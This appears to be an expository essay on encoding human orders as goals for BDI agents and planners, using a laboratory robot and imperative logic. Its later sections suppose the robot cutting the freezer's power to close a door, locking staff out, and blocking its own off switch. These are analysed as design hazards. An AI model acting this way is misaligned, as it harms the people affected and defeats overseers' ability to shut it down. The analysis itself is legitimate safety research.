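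Suppose a robot is ordered to secure the laboratory, and its program is "close the door, check that the freezer is on, lock the door". The library has recipes at the top level for closing the door by pushing it and by cutting the power. Without lookahead, the robot may cut the power. The check then fails, and the robot can't restart the freezer. With Plan around the program, the robot finds before it moves that cutting the power would make the check fail, so it clears the path and pushes the door closed.

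This is hierarchical task network planning with the plan library as its set of methods. It adds no sequences to those the library already allows, but it removes the ones that would get stuck. If P is itself a goal with a success condition, it also removes those that would finish with the condition false, because the rule for starting again does not apply during planning. So if the robot looks ahead on the goal "door closed", it will consider a sequence only if

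- the library generates it for that goal;
- the robot can execute it from the present state;
- it ends with the door closed, according to the robot's own action descriptions.

The power cut passes all three tests when the order is simply to close the door. In the program for securing the laboratory, only the programmer's check on the freezer ruled it out.

The forecast also leaves out other people's actions. If a technician opens the door just before the robot locks it, the robot can no longer complete the program, and the planning goal fails. The language cannot repair a planning goal, although an ordinary goal enclosing it can restart the whole process.

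#### When to abandon a subgoal

In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), Sardina and Padgham revised CANPLAN because its agents held on to subgoals for too long. In their example, an agent with the goal of quenching its thirst adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and has only bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal, while a CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. In the revised language, CANPLAN2, the agent gives up on the soda and buys the water.

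CANPLAN2 changes the rule for trying again so that an agent restarts a subgoal only if one of the recipes for it currently applies. If none does, the subgoal is blocked, and the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal above it. If there isn't one, the agent waits and keeps what it has done so far.

Sardina and Padgham prove that such an agent uses up the alternatives for a subgoal before abandoning the plan that contains the subgoal. They also prove that if an agent starts with no goals it believes achieved or failed, it never carries such a goal from one cycle to the next. CANPLAN did not guarantee this, and its agents could keep pursuing a goal they had already achieved.

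The revised rule depends on how well the programmer has written the contexts. If the door springs open after every push, the recipe "if the path is clear, push" always applies, so the robot never counts the subgoal as blocked. It keeps pushing and doesn't try any other means the larger goal allows. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this weakness.

CANPLAN2 also lets an agent adopt goals by itself. A programmer can write a rule such as "if the door is open, adopt the goal of getting it closed". This rule acts like a reactive maintenance goal, even though the language has only achievement goals.

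### Planning outside the library

A CANPLAN2 agent does not adopt a goal if its library has no relevant plan. A BDI agent with a first-principles planner can still pursue such a goal. In *Augmenting BDI Agents with Deliberative Planning Techniques*, Walczak, Braubach and colleagues extend an existing BDI system with a planner that searches over states. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues (2007) map the agent's mental states to a planning problem and the planner's solution back to mental states. In the laboratory, the robot's beliefs would supply the initial state, its goal the goal formula, and the table of actions the operators.

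De Silva, Sardina and Padgham described two uses for such a planner in 2009. When no recipe applies, the agent can plan for the goal itself or plan to bring about the context of a recipe it already has. The choice matters for the door if the library's only recipe is "if the path is clear, push the door shut" and the path is blocked.

If the robot plans for "door closed", it can use any executable sequence of actions that ends with the door closed, as in classical planning. The planner ignores triggers and contexts, so the robot can cut the power even though no recipe mentions it. A planner that minimizes the number of actions will choose to cut the power.

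If the robot instead plans for "path clear", the simplest solution is to clear the path. The recipe then applies, and the robot pushes the door shut with the freezer still running. The planner has filled the gap in the library, and the programmer's recipe still determines how the door closes. This outcome is not guaranteed, because a planner that may return any solution could return "cut the power, clear the path", which also ends with a clear path.

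In *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems*, Xu, Bauters and colleagues criticized earlier combinations of this kind as rigid and ad hoc. In many of them, the programmer had to decide in advance when the agent should call the planner. Their 2018 proposal gives formal rules that make planning a built-in way of achieving goals.

An agent of this kind that uses its recipes where it can, and plans only when none applies, may behave predictably for months and then do something new. The robot in the laboratory would push the door shut every day and consider the power supply only when it met a situation that its programmer had not foreseen. Reading the library would no longer be enough to find out how the robot might close the door.

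The robot's other intentions could rule out some of the planner's solutions, if the robot considers them. Khan and Lespérance write in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* that BDI languages with declarative goals ignore an agent's other intentions when selecting plans, for efficiency. Khan and Lespérance instead rank goals by priority and require the agent's chosen goals and adopted plans to be consistent with one another. A robot that also intended to keep the freezer running would then have to reject the power cut.

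A designer could also have a language model write the missing recipe. Like a planner, the model could use any of the robot's actions, whatever the library contains. But a sound planner returns only sequences that reach the goal according to the action descriptions, while a language model's recipe is not guaranteed to do so. The recipe might call for pushing the door while the path is still blocked, or end with the door open.

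The constructs in this section would catch some of these mistakes. The robot could simulate the proposed recipe before starting it, as with Plan(P), and reject it if the simulation got stuck or left the door open. If the robot ran the recipe anyway, the success condition would keep it from counting an open door as closed. Neither check would reject "cut the power", because the robot can execute it at once and it closes the door.

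## What the semantics of imperatives says an order requires

A robot ordered to "Close the door" might do so by cutting the power. Whether it has obeyed the order depends on the order's satisfaction condition, which is what has to happen for the order to count as satisfied. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether that condition is a state of the world, a change from one state to another, or an action by whoever receives the order.

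In the oldest proposal, an order requires a state to hold. Jørgensen suggested in the 1930s that the logic of imperatives reduces to the logic of ordinary statements, and Charlow describes the theory built on this idea in *Imperative Statics and Dynamics*. An order is written !φ, read "see to it that φ", and is fulfilled if and only if φ is true. "Close the door" then requires the same thing as the success condition of an achievement goal, except that the robot tests whether it believes the door is closed, while fulfilling the order depends on whether the door is in fact closed. One order implies another if fulfilling the first guarantees fulfilling the second, so "close the door and write the log" implies "write the log".

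On this view "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content, and differ only in what the speaker does with it. Žarnić (2011), in *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic*, disagrees, following the philosopher Nuel Belnap. "Let the door be shut" expresses a wish, which would be fulfilled even if a draught blew the door shut, whereas "See to it that the door is shut" asks the hearer to do something. Belnap concluded that the content of every imperative involves an agent, and that logicians who leave the agent out are treating orders as if they were statements.

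### Four orders about change

Žarnić writes orders as changes, using a notation adapted from the logician E. J. Lemmon and a theory of action from Georg Henrik von Wright. In !(p/q), p describes the situation in which the hearer starts and q the situation that should result. The left part works like a statement and is wrong if the world doesn't match it. The right part is what the hearer has to bring about. The order is in place if it meets four conditions:

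1. p is true in the initial situation.
2. q is true in every future that complies with the order.
3. q is true in at least one possible future.
4. q is false in at least one possible future.

Under the third condition, nobody can properly order a robot to close a door that has a broken hinge. The fourth condition rules out orders to bring about something that will happen no matter what anyone does.

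Putting p or its negation in each position gives four orders: produce, destroy, maintain and suppress. A fifth, !(⊤/p), leaves the starting point open because ⊤ is always true. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, have a similar set. *Goal-directed Requirements Acquisition* (Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas, 1993) divides goals into achieve, cease, maintain and avoid, each of which can depend on a condition C.

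| Order | In the laboratory | Requirements goal | Closest agent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce p: !(¬p/p) | close the open door | achieve: □(C → ◇p) | achievement goal, ◇p |
| Destroy p: !(p/¬p) | turn off the running freezer | cease: □(C → ◇¬p) | achievement goal, ◇¬p |
| Maintain p: !(p/p) | keep the freezer running | maintain: □(C → □p) | maintenance goal, □p |
| Suppress p: !(¬p/¬p) | keep the log empty | avoid: □(C → □¬p) | maintenance goal, □¬p |
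| See to it that p: !(⊤/p) | have the door closed, whatever its position now | no separate type | achievement goal that tests for success first |

Žarnić does not make this comparison, and the table matches the entries only by the form of their conditions. Agent languages don't need a separate goal type for destroying or suppressing something, because a goal condition can contain a negation.

The first and last rows differ when the door is already closed. If "Close the door" is an order to produce a closed door, the speaker is then mistaken about the situation, and a helpful hearer would say so. An agent running the achievement goal A(s, f) treats every order as "see to it that", so it finds that s is true and drops the goal as achieved.

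The match is weakest for "maintain". The order !(p/p) covers one change, from a situation to the next, whereas □p covers every state of a run. To cover a whole run, the speaker would have to repeat the order at every step. The order also requires p to be true at the start, so if p is "the door is closed", it doesn't fit a robot facing an open door.

In von Wright's theory, an agent also maintains a state only if that state would otherwise have ended. He describes an act by its initial state, its end state, and the counter-state, which would have come about if the agent had remained passive. If nobody is going to touch a closed door, a robot cannot keep it closed in his sense, because the door would stay closed anyway.

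The proactive maintenance goals of Thangarajah and colleagues have the same structure. Their preventive goal applies when the agent believes that the door is closed (the initial state) and predicts that it will open (the counter-state). A purely reactive agent never maintains anything in von Wright's sense, because it waits until the door has been opened and then produces the closed state.

The change notation also helps separate three ways of contradicting "Close the door". A second technician could say "Keep it open", "Let it stay open" or "You don't have to close it". To keep the door open, the robot has to stop other people from closing it. To let it stay open, the robot only has to leave the door alone, and it does nothing wrong if a colleague shuts it. The third reply removes the duty to close the door and leaves the robot free to close it or not. Žarnić wrote in 2011 that no semantic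 system had yet handled all three.

An agent programmer would encode each differently: a maintenance goal for "door open", a ban on the robot's own door-closing actions, and, in GOAL, drop(door closed). A maintenance goal would be wrong for "Let it stay open", because the robot might then hold the door against someone trying to leave.

### Orders as actions

Barker (2012), in *Imperatives Denote Actions*, goes further and argues that an imperative's meaning is an action. He represents an action as a set of pairs ⟨w, w′⟩, where w is the world before the action and w′ the world after it. "Sit down!" pairs the present world with every world in which the hearer then sits, in whichever chair. He develops the idea in a fragment of dynamic logic, which computer scientists invented to reason about programs and Krister Segerberg applied to imperatives in 1990.

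Barker's evidence comes largely from the verbs that people can use in an order. "Get tall!" is acceptable but "Be tall!" is not. He explains this by requiring that the result come from the hearer's conscious choice. "Be sad!" is odd for the same reason, while "Don't be sad!" is fine because not being sad takes willpower. He also compares "Kiss John!", said to Mary, with "Be kissed by Mary!", said to John. Both seem to correspond to the statement that Mary kisses John, but only the first describes something the hearer does.

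This evidence counts against treating an order as a plain description of a state, but it is less decisive than it looks. The linguist Paul Portner, who holds that imperatives denote properties that go on the hearer's to-do list, accepts "Be kissed by Mary!" as grammatical. Barker also argues that "Sit down!" is neither true nor false, but concedes that Portner's account explains this as well as his own does.

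Declarative goals have no such restriction. An agent can adopt ◇φ for any φ that its language can express, including "it has stopped raining". The formula does not specify who should bring φ about, or whether anybody can.

The procedural goal ◇done(a) is the agent goal closest to Barker's actions, but how closely they match depends on how much detail a state contains. Barker's worlds are complete, so a world in which the robot pushed the door shut differs from one in which the wind did. The laboratory model has only five yes/no features. If the path is clear, a push by the robot and a gust of wind lead from the same starting state to the same end state, so it's impossible to tell from those two states which one shut the door. This is why van Riemsdijk and colleagues need the extra expression done(a).

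Reading an order as an action also leaves the agent more choice than a programmer might expect. "Close the door", read this way, includes every way of closing the door, so a robot that closes it by cutting the power has carried out the order. A more specific verb phrase, such as "push the door shut", narrows the choice. A perform goal in a BDI language is narrower for a different reason, because the library contains only the recipes that somebody wrote.

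Charlow's account in *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives* (2013) fits agent programs in another way. On this account, the meaning of !φ is a property of plans, which a plan has if it is settled on seeing to it that φ. This separates accepting an order from fulfilling it, and either can happen without the other. A robot accepts "Close the door" when "door closed" enters its goal base, and fulfils it when the door closes.

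### What the verb says about the goal

Linguists often sort verb phrases by how the event or condition extends in time, using four classes that Zeno Vendler described in 1957. The class of an order's verb phrase gives a programmer a reasonable first guess about how to encode the order.

| Class | How it unfolds | Example | First choice of encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | goes on, with no built-in end | patrol the corridor | perform goal, usually with a time limit |
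| Accomplishment | takes time and has a built-in end | write the log | achievement goal for the result |
| Achievement | happens at a moment | reach the door | achievement goal for the result |
| State | lasts, without any process | be quiet | maintenance goal |

A quick way to tell an activity from an accomplishment is to consider what the robot has done if it is interrupted. Patrolling is an activity, because a robot that stops halfway through its patrol has still patrolled. Writing the log is an accomplishment, since the robot hasn't written it until the entry is complete, and that completed entry is a result to test for.

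Vendler and agent languages use the word "achievement" differently. For Vendler, an achievement is an event with no duration, such as reaching a door or spotting a technician, but an agent may work on an achievement goal for hours. "Write the log" is an accomplishment in Vendler's terms, but for most purposes it is an achievement goal for an agent.

Vendler's classes apply to the whole phrase rather than to the verb. "Push the trolley" is an activity, but adding "to the lift" makes it an accomplishment and gives the robot a state to check. An order that uses one of Vendler's achievements, such as "find the key", names only the final moment, so the agent's plan has to include all the steps that lead up to it.

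The grammar of an order still doesn't show the speaker's purpose. "Patrol the corridor" describes an activity, but the security manager who says it may only care that no intruder gets in. If the order is encoded as a perform goal, the patrol counts as a success even if the robot walks past an open window. A technician who says "Close the door" to test the robot's arm wants the activity, although the phrase has a built-in end.

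### If the wind shuts the door

Suppose a technician tells a robot, "Close the door", and a gust of wind shuts it before the robot gets there. If the order's satisfaction condition is a state, the order is satisfied. If the condition is an action by the robot, the order is not satisfied and can't be while the door stays shut.

Most people who give this order would be content. That fits the achievement goal, which the robot drops once it believes that the door is closed. With a perform goal, the robot keeps looking for a chance to complete a recipe. The laboratory robot has no action that opens the door, so it can only wait. A robot that could open the door and planned for ◇done(push) would have a reason to open it and push it shut again. This would please a technician testing the arm, but anyone else would think the robot was broken.

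The two readings also lead to different reports. If the wind closes the door, "The door is closed" is correct but "I closed the door" is false. A robot that records every dropped achievement goal as its own success would make the second report. If somebody uses those records to decide whether the arm needs servicing, the program should record the action separately from the result.

A different problem arises if everyone could see, before the technician spoke, that the wind was about to shut the door. *Notes on imperatives* (Veltman, 2018) proposes a rule of conversation for such cases, that a speaker should give an order only if the hearer seems unlikely to do the thing spontaneously. An order that breaks this rule is pointless, but the desired state can still come about, so the order can still be satisfied in the sense of Charlow's fulfilment theory.

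Žarnić includes part of what an order requires in the meaning of the imperative. In an ideal case, "Shut the door" leads the hearer to believe that the door is not shut, that she can shut it, and that it will stay open unless she does. If she already believes that it will shut without her, the order clashes with her beliefs. In von Wright's terms, the end state is then the same as the counter-state (the state that would result if she did not act), so she produces nothing and only lets the door close.

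The formal version in Žarnić's paper is weaker. It requires only that the door be open in some possible future, which may be one the hearer could bring about. If she could hold the door open against the wind, the order passes the test, even though the wind will shut the door if she does nothing. The weak test therefore requires only that the hearer could have made a difference, while the strict test requires that her action make the difference.

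Without this requirement, a logic of imperatives can count whatever is bound to happen as commanded. Žarnić gives a short proof that this happens in an influential logic Brian Chellas published in 1971. Cohen and Levesque's model of goals has the same flaw, since an agent's chosen worlds all contain whatever it believes is inevitable. GOAL avoids only the simplest version of the flaw. Its agents can't adopt a goal they believe is already true, but they can adopt one they believe will come true by itself, and may then waste effort on it.

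### "Post the letter or burn it"

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the best-known puzzle about imperatives in 1941. The statement "You posted the letter" implies "You posted the letter or burned it". The same inference turns "Post the letter" into "Post the letter or burn it", which seems to let the hearer burn the letter.

On the fulfilment theory, "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it", because anyone who posts the letter fulfils both orders. But the theory leaves out the choice that an order with "or" offers. If a mother says "Do your homework or help your father in the kitchen", her son may reasonably assume that either will do. On Veltman's account, this choice is part of what the order means.

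Veltman represents a plan as a set of to-do lists, and the agent may pick any one of them. "Post the letter" gives a single list with one entry, and "Post the letter or burn it" gives two lists with one entry each. He considers two tests of whether an order is compatible with an existing plan. Under the stricter test, an agent that plans to post the letter cannot simply add "post it or burn it", because it could carry out the new order by burning the letter without posting it.

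Žarnić locates the mistake in the chain of reasoning. He lists the possible outcomes (the letter is in the box, burned, or neither) and crosses out those that an order excludes. "Post the letter" leaves only the outcome in which the letter is in the box. "Post it or burn it" would not cross out that outcome, so on his definition it follows from "post the letter". Taken alone, "post it or burn it" also leaves the outcome in which the letter is burned, so it implies that burning might be a good idea. "Post the letter" does not imply this. Each step is acceptable if the hearer considers only the order it starts from, but she can't join the steps together.

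GOAL takes the first step automatically. De Boer and colleagues define its goal base so that an agent with the goal "posted" also has the goal "posted or burned", unless it already believes the latter. Whether this changes what the agent does depends on the rules that the programmer has written. Suppose the program has only this one:

- G(posted) → do(post)

The agent posts the letter, comes to believe "posted", and drops both goals at once. The weaker goal has made no difference. But suppose the agent sometimes receives the order "post it or burn it" as well, and the programmer has added a rule for that case:

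- G(posted ∨ burned) → do(burn)

Now an agent with the order "post the letter" satisfies the condition of both rules. The language doesn't determine which rule it applies first. If it burns the letter, it drops the weaker goal as achieved. Under GOAL's default commitment, it keeps the goal "posted" forever, even though it can no longer achieve it.

The second rule makes the mistake that Žarnić describes. It treats "posted or burned" as if it were the whole order, when it may be only a consequence of a stricter one. The programmer can repair it by also testing that the stricter goals are absent:

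- G(posted ∨ burned) ∧ ¬G(posted) ∧ ¬G(burned) → do(burn)

An agent that plans directly for the success condition "posted" never has this problem, because it derives no weaker goals.

A related puzzle about "and" is more dangerous for GOAL. Charlow's example is the order "Put the stunt double in a protective suit and light him on fire". Nobody should infer "Light the stunt double on fire" from this order, but GOAL does, because the goal "in the suit and on fire" entails the goal "on fire". If the agent has a rule for achieving "on fire" by lighting a match, that rule may run before the agent has fetched the suit.

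The same inference is useful elsewhere, since it lets the agent in the bookshop example buy its two books one at a time. Splitting a goal is safe for the books because buying one doesn't make it harmful to lack the other. For the stunt, the programmer has to put the order of events into the rule:

- B(in the suit) ∧ G(on fire) → do(light)

Charlow suggests that "and" between two actions often means "and then". On that reading, the original order specifies a sequence, but the formula "in the suit and on fire" leaves it out, so the sequence is lost before the agent starts work.

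### "Say hello to John, if you meet him"

Piwek (2000), in *Imperatives, Commitment and Action*, uses the order "if you meet John, say hello to him" to show what goes wrong when a hearer only has to make a formula true. In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so a hearer who hides from John all day would count as complying.

Triggered maintenance goals have the same loophole. Suppose the order "Whenever somebody is in the laboratory, keep the door closed until they leave" is written as □(τ → (φ U τ′)), where τ means that somebody is inside, φ that the door is closed, and τ′ that they have left. If the room is empty, a robot can satisfy the formula by closing and locking the door, because then nobody can enter and τ is never true. A planner that minimizes the number of actions would choose this over shutting the door after every visitor.

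Dastani and colleagues' translation of the formula doesn't lead an agent to do this, because their agent only waits for the trigger and has no reason to prevent it. The loophole does matter for an agent that plans directly from the formula, and for anyone who uses the formula to judge a run afterwards.

Sometimes the speaker would like the robot to prevent the condition. If the order is "Write the log if the freezer stops", the speaker won't object if the robot keeps the freezer running. Charlow points out that the best way to make an "if … then" formula true may be to make its first part false. The formula for the freezer has the same form as the one for John, so the robot can't work out from the formulas that preventing the condition is welcome with the freezer but dodges the order about John.

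Under Veltman's rule for conditionals, the hearer divides the possibilities she considers open into those where the condition holds and those where it doesn't. She applies the order to the first group and leaves her plans for the second unchanged, rather than treating the whole order as one formula to make true. Someone who never meets John therefore has no instruction about greeting him, and it would be misleading to say that she either obeyed or disobeyed.

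In AgentSpeak a programmer gets a similar effect with a plan whose trigger is a new belief:

```
+met_john : true <- say_hello.
```

The agent has no goal concerning John until it believes it has met him. It will not hide from him to satisfy the order, but it may miss him because it takes a different corridor to pursue another goal. If the speaker actually wants John to get a greeting, "say hello to John" should be an unconditional goal.

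#### Orders for when another order has failed

Some conditional orders apply only if somebody has already broken another one. Charlow's example is the pair "Don't rob Jones" and "If you rob Jones, do it gently". If both orders are written as formulas to make true, the first entails the second, so the second adds nothing. But the second order matters to someone who is going to rob Jones anyway.

The laboratory has a less criminal version: "Keep the freezer on" and "If it stops, write the log". A programmer might combine them into one goal:

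□(freezer on) ∧ □(freezer off → ◇log written)

The combined goal is equivalent to □(freezer on), since a freezer that never stops makes the second part true. Once the freezer has stopped, a planner can't find a run that satisfies the combined goal, whether or not the robot writes the log. To get the log written, the programmer has to keep the second order as a separate goal, or as a plan that the belief "freezer off" triggers.

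#### When the robot doesn't know whether the condition holds

Charlow has another argument against writing conditional orders as !(φ → ψ). A speaker might give this advice about packing:

- If it rains, take the umbrella and leave the sunglasses.
- If it doesn't rain, take the sunglasses and leave the umbrella.
- Bring both, since we don't know.

This is sensible advice. But if each conditional is a formula to make true, nobody can follow all three instructions, because whatever the weather, one of the conditionals requires leaving something behind. An agent whose plans respond to beliefs has no difficulty at first. Neither conditional applies until it believes that it is raining or believes that it isn't, so it packs both items.

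Veltman discusses a case from Kolodny and MacFarlane with much higher stakes. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, A or B, and nobody knows which. Water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, all ten die if the rescuers block the other shaft and send all the water into theirs, and one dies if the rescuers block neither. The orders are "If the miners are in shaft A, block shaft A" and "If they are in shaft B, block shaft B".

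In ordinary logic, these and the fact that the miners are in A or B imply that somebody blocks A or blocks B. A planner that adopted this conclusion as its goal could satisfy it by blocking either shaft. If the miners are equally likely to be in each shaft, the planner would have an even chance of killing ten people to save one.

On Veltman's account, the orders support only "Block A" or "Block B" as two separate possibilities, and the rescuers don't know which order applies to them. The orders don't support "Block A or B", which would offer a choice. GOAL does not draw this dangerous conclusion either, because it derives each new goal from a single goal, never from a goal combined with a belief. A BDI agent with one plan for "miners in A" and another for "miners in B" does nothing until it believes one or the other. If it never does, it blocks neither shaft, and nine miners survive.

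## Which encodings allow any reachable means

The laboratory is small enough to list every way of getting the door closed. As long as the staff leave the door alone, the robot can close it with a single action only by cutting the power. It can execute eight different sequences of two actions from the starting state, and six of them end with the door closed:

1. clear the path, push the door shut
2. clear the path, cut the power
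3. cut the power, clear the path
4. cut the power, lock the door
5. cut the power, write the log
6. write the log, cut the power

Five of the six sequences that close the door also cut the power. Two more sequences clear the path and write the log, in either order, and leave the door open. All seventeen executable sequences of three actions end with the door closed, and thirteen of them cut the power.

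These counts show how little the goal "door closed" rules out. They are not probabilities, because a planner doesn't choose plans at random, and they depend on how the programmer divided the robot's behaviour into actions. If "clear the path and push" were one action, the two methods would be equally short.

A robot whose library holds only the recipe "clear the path, push the door shut" can produce only the first plan on the list. A robot given the fixed procedure "clear the path, push the door shut, write the log" can produce only one of the seventeen longer sequences. Neither robot ever cuts the power, even if somebody interferes.

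### A logic in which any sufficient plan will do

In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic in which all six plans are correct conclusions from the goal. Its rules preserve *satisfactoriness*, as ordinary rules of inference preserve truth. If a plan would satisfy a given set of wishes, so would any plan inferred from it.

Kenny's logic reverses the direction of ordinary inference. In ordinary logic, "the robot cuts the power" and "if the robot cuts the power, the door closes" together imply "the door closes". In Kenny's logic, a reasoner can infer "let the robot cut the power" from the goal "let the door be closed", because cutting the power guarantees that the door closes. In general, a plan p follows from a plan q if p entails q, given the facts.

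Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it" is therefore invalid, since someone could carry out the second plan without posting the letter. But "post the letter and burn down the house" follows from "post the letter", because anyone who does both has posted the letter. A classical planner similarly allows extra actions when it counts "write the log, cut the power" as a solution.

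*The Inference to the Best Means* (1976) names Kenny and Elizabeth Anscombe as philosophers who think that practical reasoning permits inferences with no counterpart in theoretical reasoning. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, rejects the step from an end to a sufficient means as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In his example, a man wants money and could get it by robbing a miserly uncle. Kaneko (2024), in *Practical Syllogisms*, also finds that a desire and a belief about how to fulfil it do not entail the action in standard symbolic logic.

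Aune holds that only a necessary means can be deduced from an end. When there are several ways of reaching the end, the agent has to choose. Information about the options makes that choice reasonable or rash but does not logically imply it. In the laboratory, neither pushing the door nor cutting the power is necessary, so the robot could deduce only that it must do one or the other.

Kenny's logic can rule out robbing the uncle, because it evaluates a plan against a whole set of wishes. According to Goddard's *A logic and semantics for imperatives*, Kenny holds that every imperative refers to a set of its speaker's wishes. If the man also wishes not to commit a crime, robbing his uncle no longer satisfies the set. If the technician's wishes include "freezer on", only the first of the six plans is satisfactory. Adding a wish can therefore invalidate a correct conclusion, which adding a premise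 never does in ordinary logic. The weakness is that a plan still counts as satisfactory if it violates only wishes that nobody has written down.

*Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) distinguishes three grounds for adopting a means: it is necessary, it is the best one, or it is good enough. Optimal planning corresponds to choosing the best means, and satisficing planning to choosing one that is good enough. If each action has a cost of 1, the power cut qualifies on both of these grounds.

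### Three conditions for unrestricted pursuit

A classical planner and an AgentSpeak agent can both receive the order to close the door, but only the planner will cut the power when its programmer hasn't thought of it. The following explanation is a proposal, not an established result. An agent pursues a goal by any means it can find if three conditions hold:

1. *Outcome*: the agent judges success by the resulting state alone, and not by how it got there.
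2. *Search*: the agent looks for plans among all its actions, and not only among recipes or rules that somebody has written.
3. *Renewal*: when an attempt fails, the agent tries again and may use different means.

One way to test the proposal is to remove each condition in turn.

Without the outcome condition, the goal might be ◇done(push). A planner then clears the path and pushes. Five of the seventeen three-action sequences contain a push, and only one of those five cuts the power, as an unnecessary last step. But a goal that names one action doesn't restrict the others. If the robot could also clear its path by tipping a rack of samples onto the floor, a planner might choose that way to reach the push. The outcome condition is therefore a matter of degree, and a goal restricts the means only to the extent that it describes the steps.

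Without the search condition, the robot can use only its recipes or rules, however persistent it is. If it can only clear the path and push, and the obstacle is too heavy, it will retry or wait while the door stays open.

Removing renewal doesn't rule out a harmful choice of means, because a classical planner plans once and its first plan may already be to cut the power. But renewal weakens the protection that action costs provide, since costs then determine only the order in which the agent tries the available means. Suppose a high cost on cutting the power has led the planner to choose the push, and the robot then discovers that it can't move the obstacle. Without renewal, it stops there and the freezer keeps running, whereas with renewal it plans again and cuts the power.

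The proposal therefore needs correcting. The first two conditions are enough for an agent to choose any means, and the third makes the agent likely to keep trying different means until one works. The table applies all three conditions to the designs from the earlier sections.

| Design | Outcome | Search | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | yes, the last state of the plan | yes | no, it plans once |
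| GOAL | yes, according to the agent's beliefs | no, it uses the programmer's rules | yes, by default |
| AgentSpeak(L) | no, the goal ends with the plan | no, it uses the library | only if the programmer writes plans for failure |
| Goal(s, P, f) | yes, according to the agent's beliefs | no, though it can chain the recipes in P | yes |
| CANPLAN, planning for a goal | yes, according to its action descriptions | no, only sequences that the library generates | only through an ordinary goal around the planning goal |
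| BDI agent with a first-principles planner | yes | yes, if no recipe applies and it plans for the goal itself | yes |

Only the last design meets all three, and only when its recipes run out.

A "no" in the search column describes how people normally use a language, but a programmer can use it differently. In GOAL, she could give every action a rule whose only test is G(door closed). The robot would then take any available action until it believed the door was closed. Its first action could be to cut the power, even though it would not look ahead.

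### The wish-granting machine

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, that meets the three conditions without being an agent. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The reset depends only on the outcome, any physically possible course of events can bring that outcome about, and every failure leads to another attempt.

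In the story, a person in a wheelchair uses the pump to try to get his mother out of a burning building. He cannot enter an English sentence, so he makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky then supposes that the user rules out explosions, and this time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A button for registering regret does not help either, because a falling beam kills the user before he can press it.

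The pump can also handle degrees of desirability. It weights each outcome's original probability by the chance that the outcome avoids a reset. If a fair coin triggers a reset 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

Under this rule, the explosion in the story requires a function that rises very steeply with distance. Suppose that an ordinary rescue, which takes the mother 50 metres from the building, originally has a chance of 1 in 10, and an explosion that throws her 100 metres has a chance of 1 in a million. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion counts double, but a rescue is still 50,000 times more likely. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the function favours the greater distance by a factor of more than 100,000. Yudkowsky does describe setting the function to push the result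 as high as possible, which might be steep enough. But a pump that only required the mother to be outside would usually produce one of the common ways people get out of burning buildings, some of which are also bad.

The laboratory planner does not favour common means in this way. It selects the power cut because that plan is short, even though people rarely close a door that way. The danger of specifying only an outcome therefore depends partly on whether means are selected for being common, for taking few steps, or for producing an extreme result.

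Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, because nobody can foresee which values will be needed to judge the path the machine takes. In Kenny's terms, the set of wishes has to be complete. This conclusion is too strong for the robot, which has only five actions. A technician can rule out both of its irreversible actions by adding "freezer on" and "door unlocked" to "door closed". The conclusion becomes more plausible as the number of actions grows beyond what anyone can list.

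In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a foreword because people were citing the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He replied that the machine in the story is not an AI. The essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what goals a designer has to give a system, not for what the system could predict or understand. Similarly, a planner may be able to predict that the freezer will stop, but the prediction affects its choice only if the goal or the costs mention the freezer.

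### When a step is itself a state to reach

A procedure limits the robot's means only where its steps are actions that the robot executes directly. Suppose the technician orders, "Get the door closed, then write the log." This has the form of a procedure, but its first step describes a state. If the robot searches for a way to reach that state, it can cut the power to close the door and then write the log, just as it could if the whole order were a state to reach.

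Breaking the step down further helps only partly. In the procedure "get the path clear, push the door shut, write the log", only the first step leaves the means unspecified. But a planner that may return any solution could cut the power before clearing the path. The door would then already be closed, so the robot could not push it shut, and the procedure would fail after the freezer had stopped. Looking ahead over the whole procedure prevents this.

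A fixed procedure can therefore fail to restrict an agent if the planner fills in its steps. An action that is primitive for the planner may also be a goal for another part of the system. "Push the door shut" is a single action in the laboratory model, but a real robot would need a motion planner to find a path for the arm, and the arm could knock over a flask on the way unless the motion planner's goal or constraints ruled that out. Anyone who checks only the top-level plan would miss this freedom, because the table of actions doesn't show it.

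### A lasting reason to prevent interference

A robot with the achievement goal "door closed" has a reason to deal with obstacles until the door closes. If it closes the door by cutting the power, that reason lasts for only one action. A proactive maintenance goal gives the robot a reason to act even while the door is closed and nothing has gone wrong.

When the robot forecasts that a technician will open the door, its preventive goal leads it to lock the door. From the starting state, it can do this in two actions, by cutting the power and locking, or in three, by clearing the path, pushing and locking. The shorter plan shuts everyone out and also stops the freezer.

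Whether the robot would also resist being switched off depends on what its model contains. The laboratory model has no feature for whether the robot is on. Suppose a programmer adds one, and the robot can forecast that the door will stay open if somebody opens it while the robot is off. A forecast that it is about to be switched off then triggers the preventive goal. The robot could still meet this goal by locking the door, and then it would no longer need to be on. But if the door had no lock, blocking the switch might be the only way to meet the goal.

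A reactive maintenance goal does not lead to this, even if it lasts just as long, because the robot acts only once it believes the door is open. An end condition that covers the technician's wish to switch the robot off also helps. If the robot learns of the wish in time, the goal ends before the robot has anything to prevent.

### Instrumental goals

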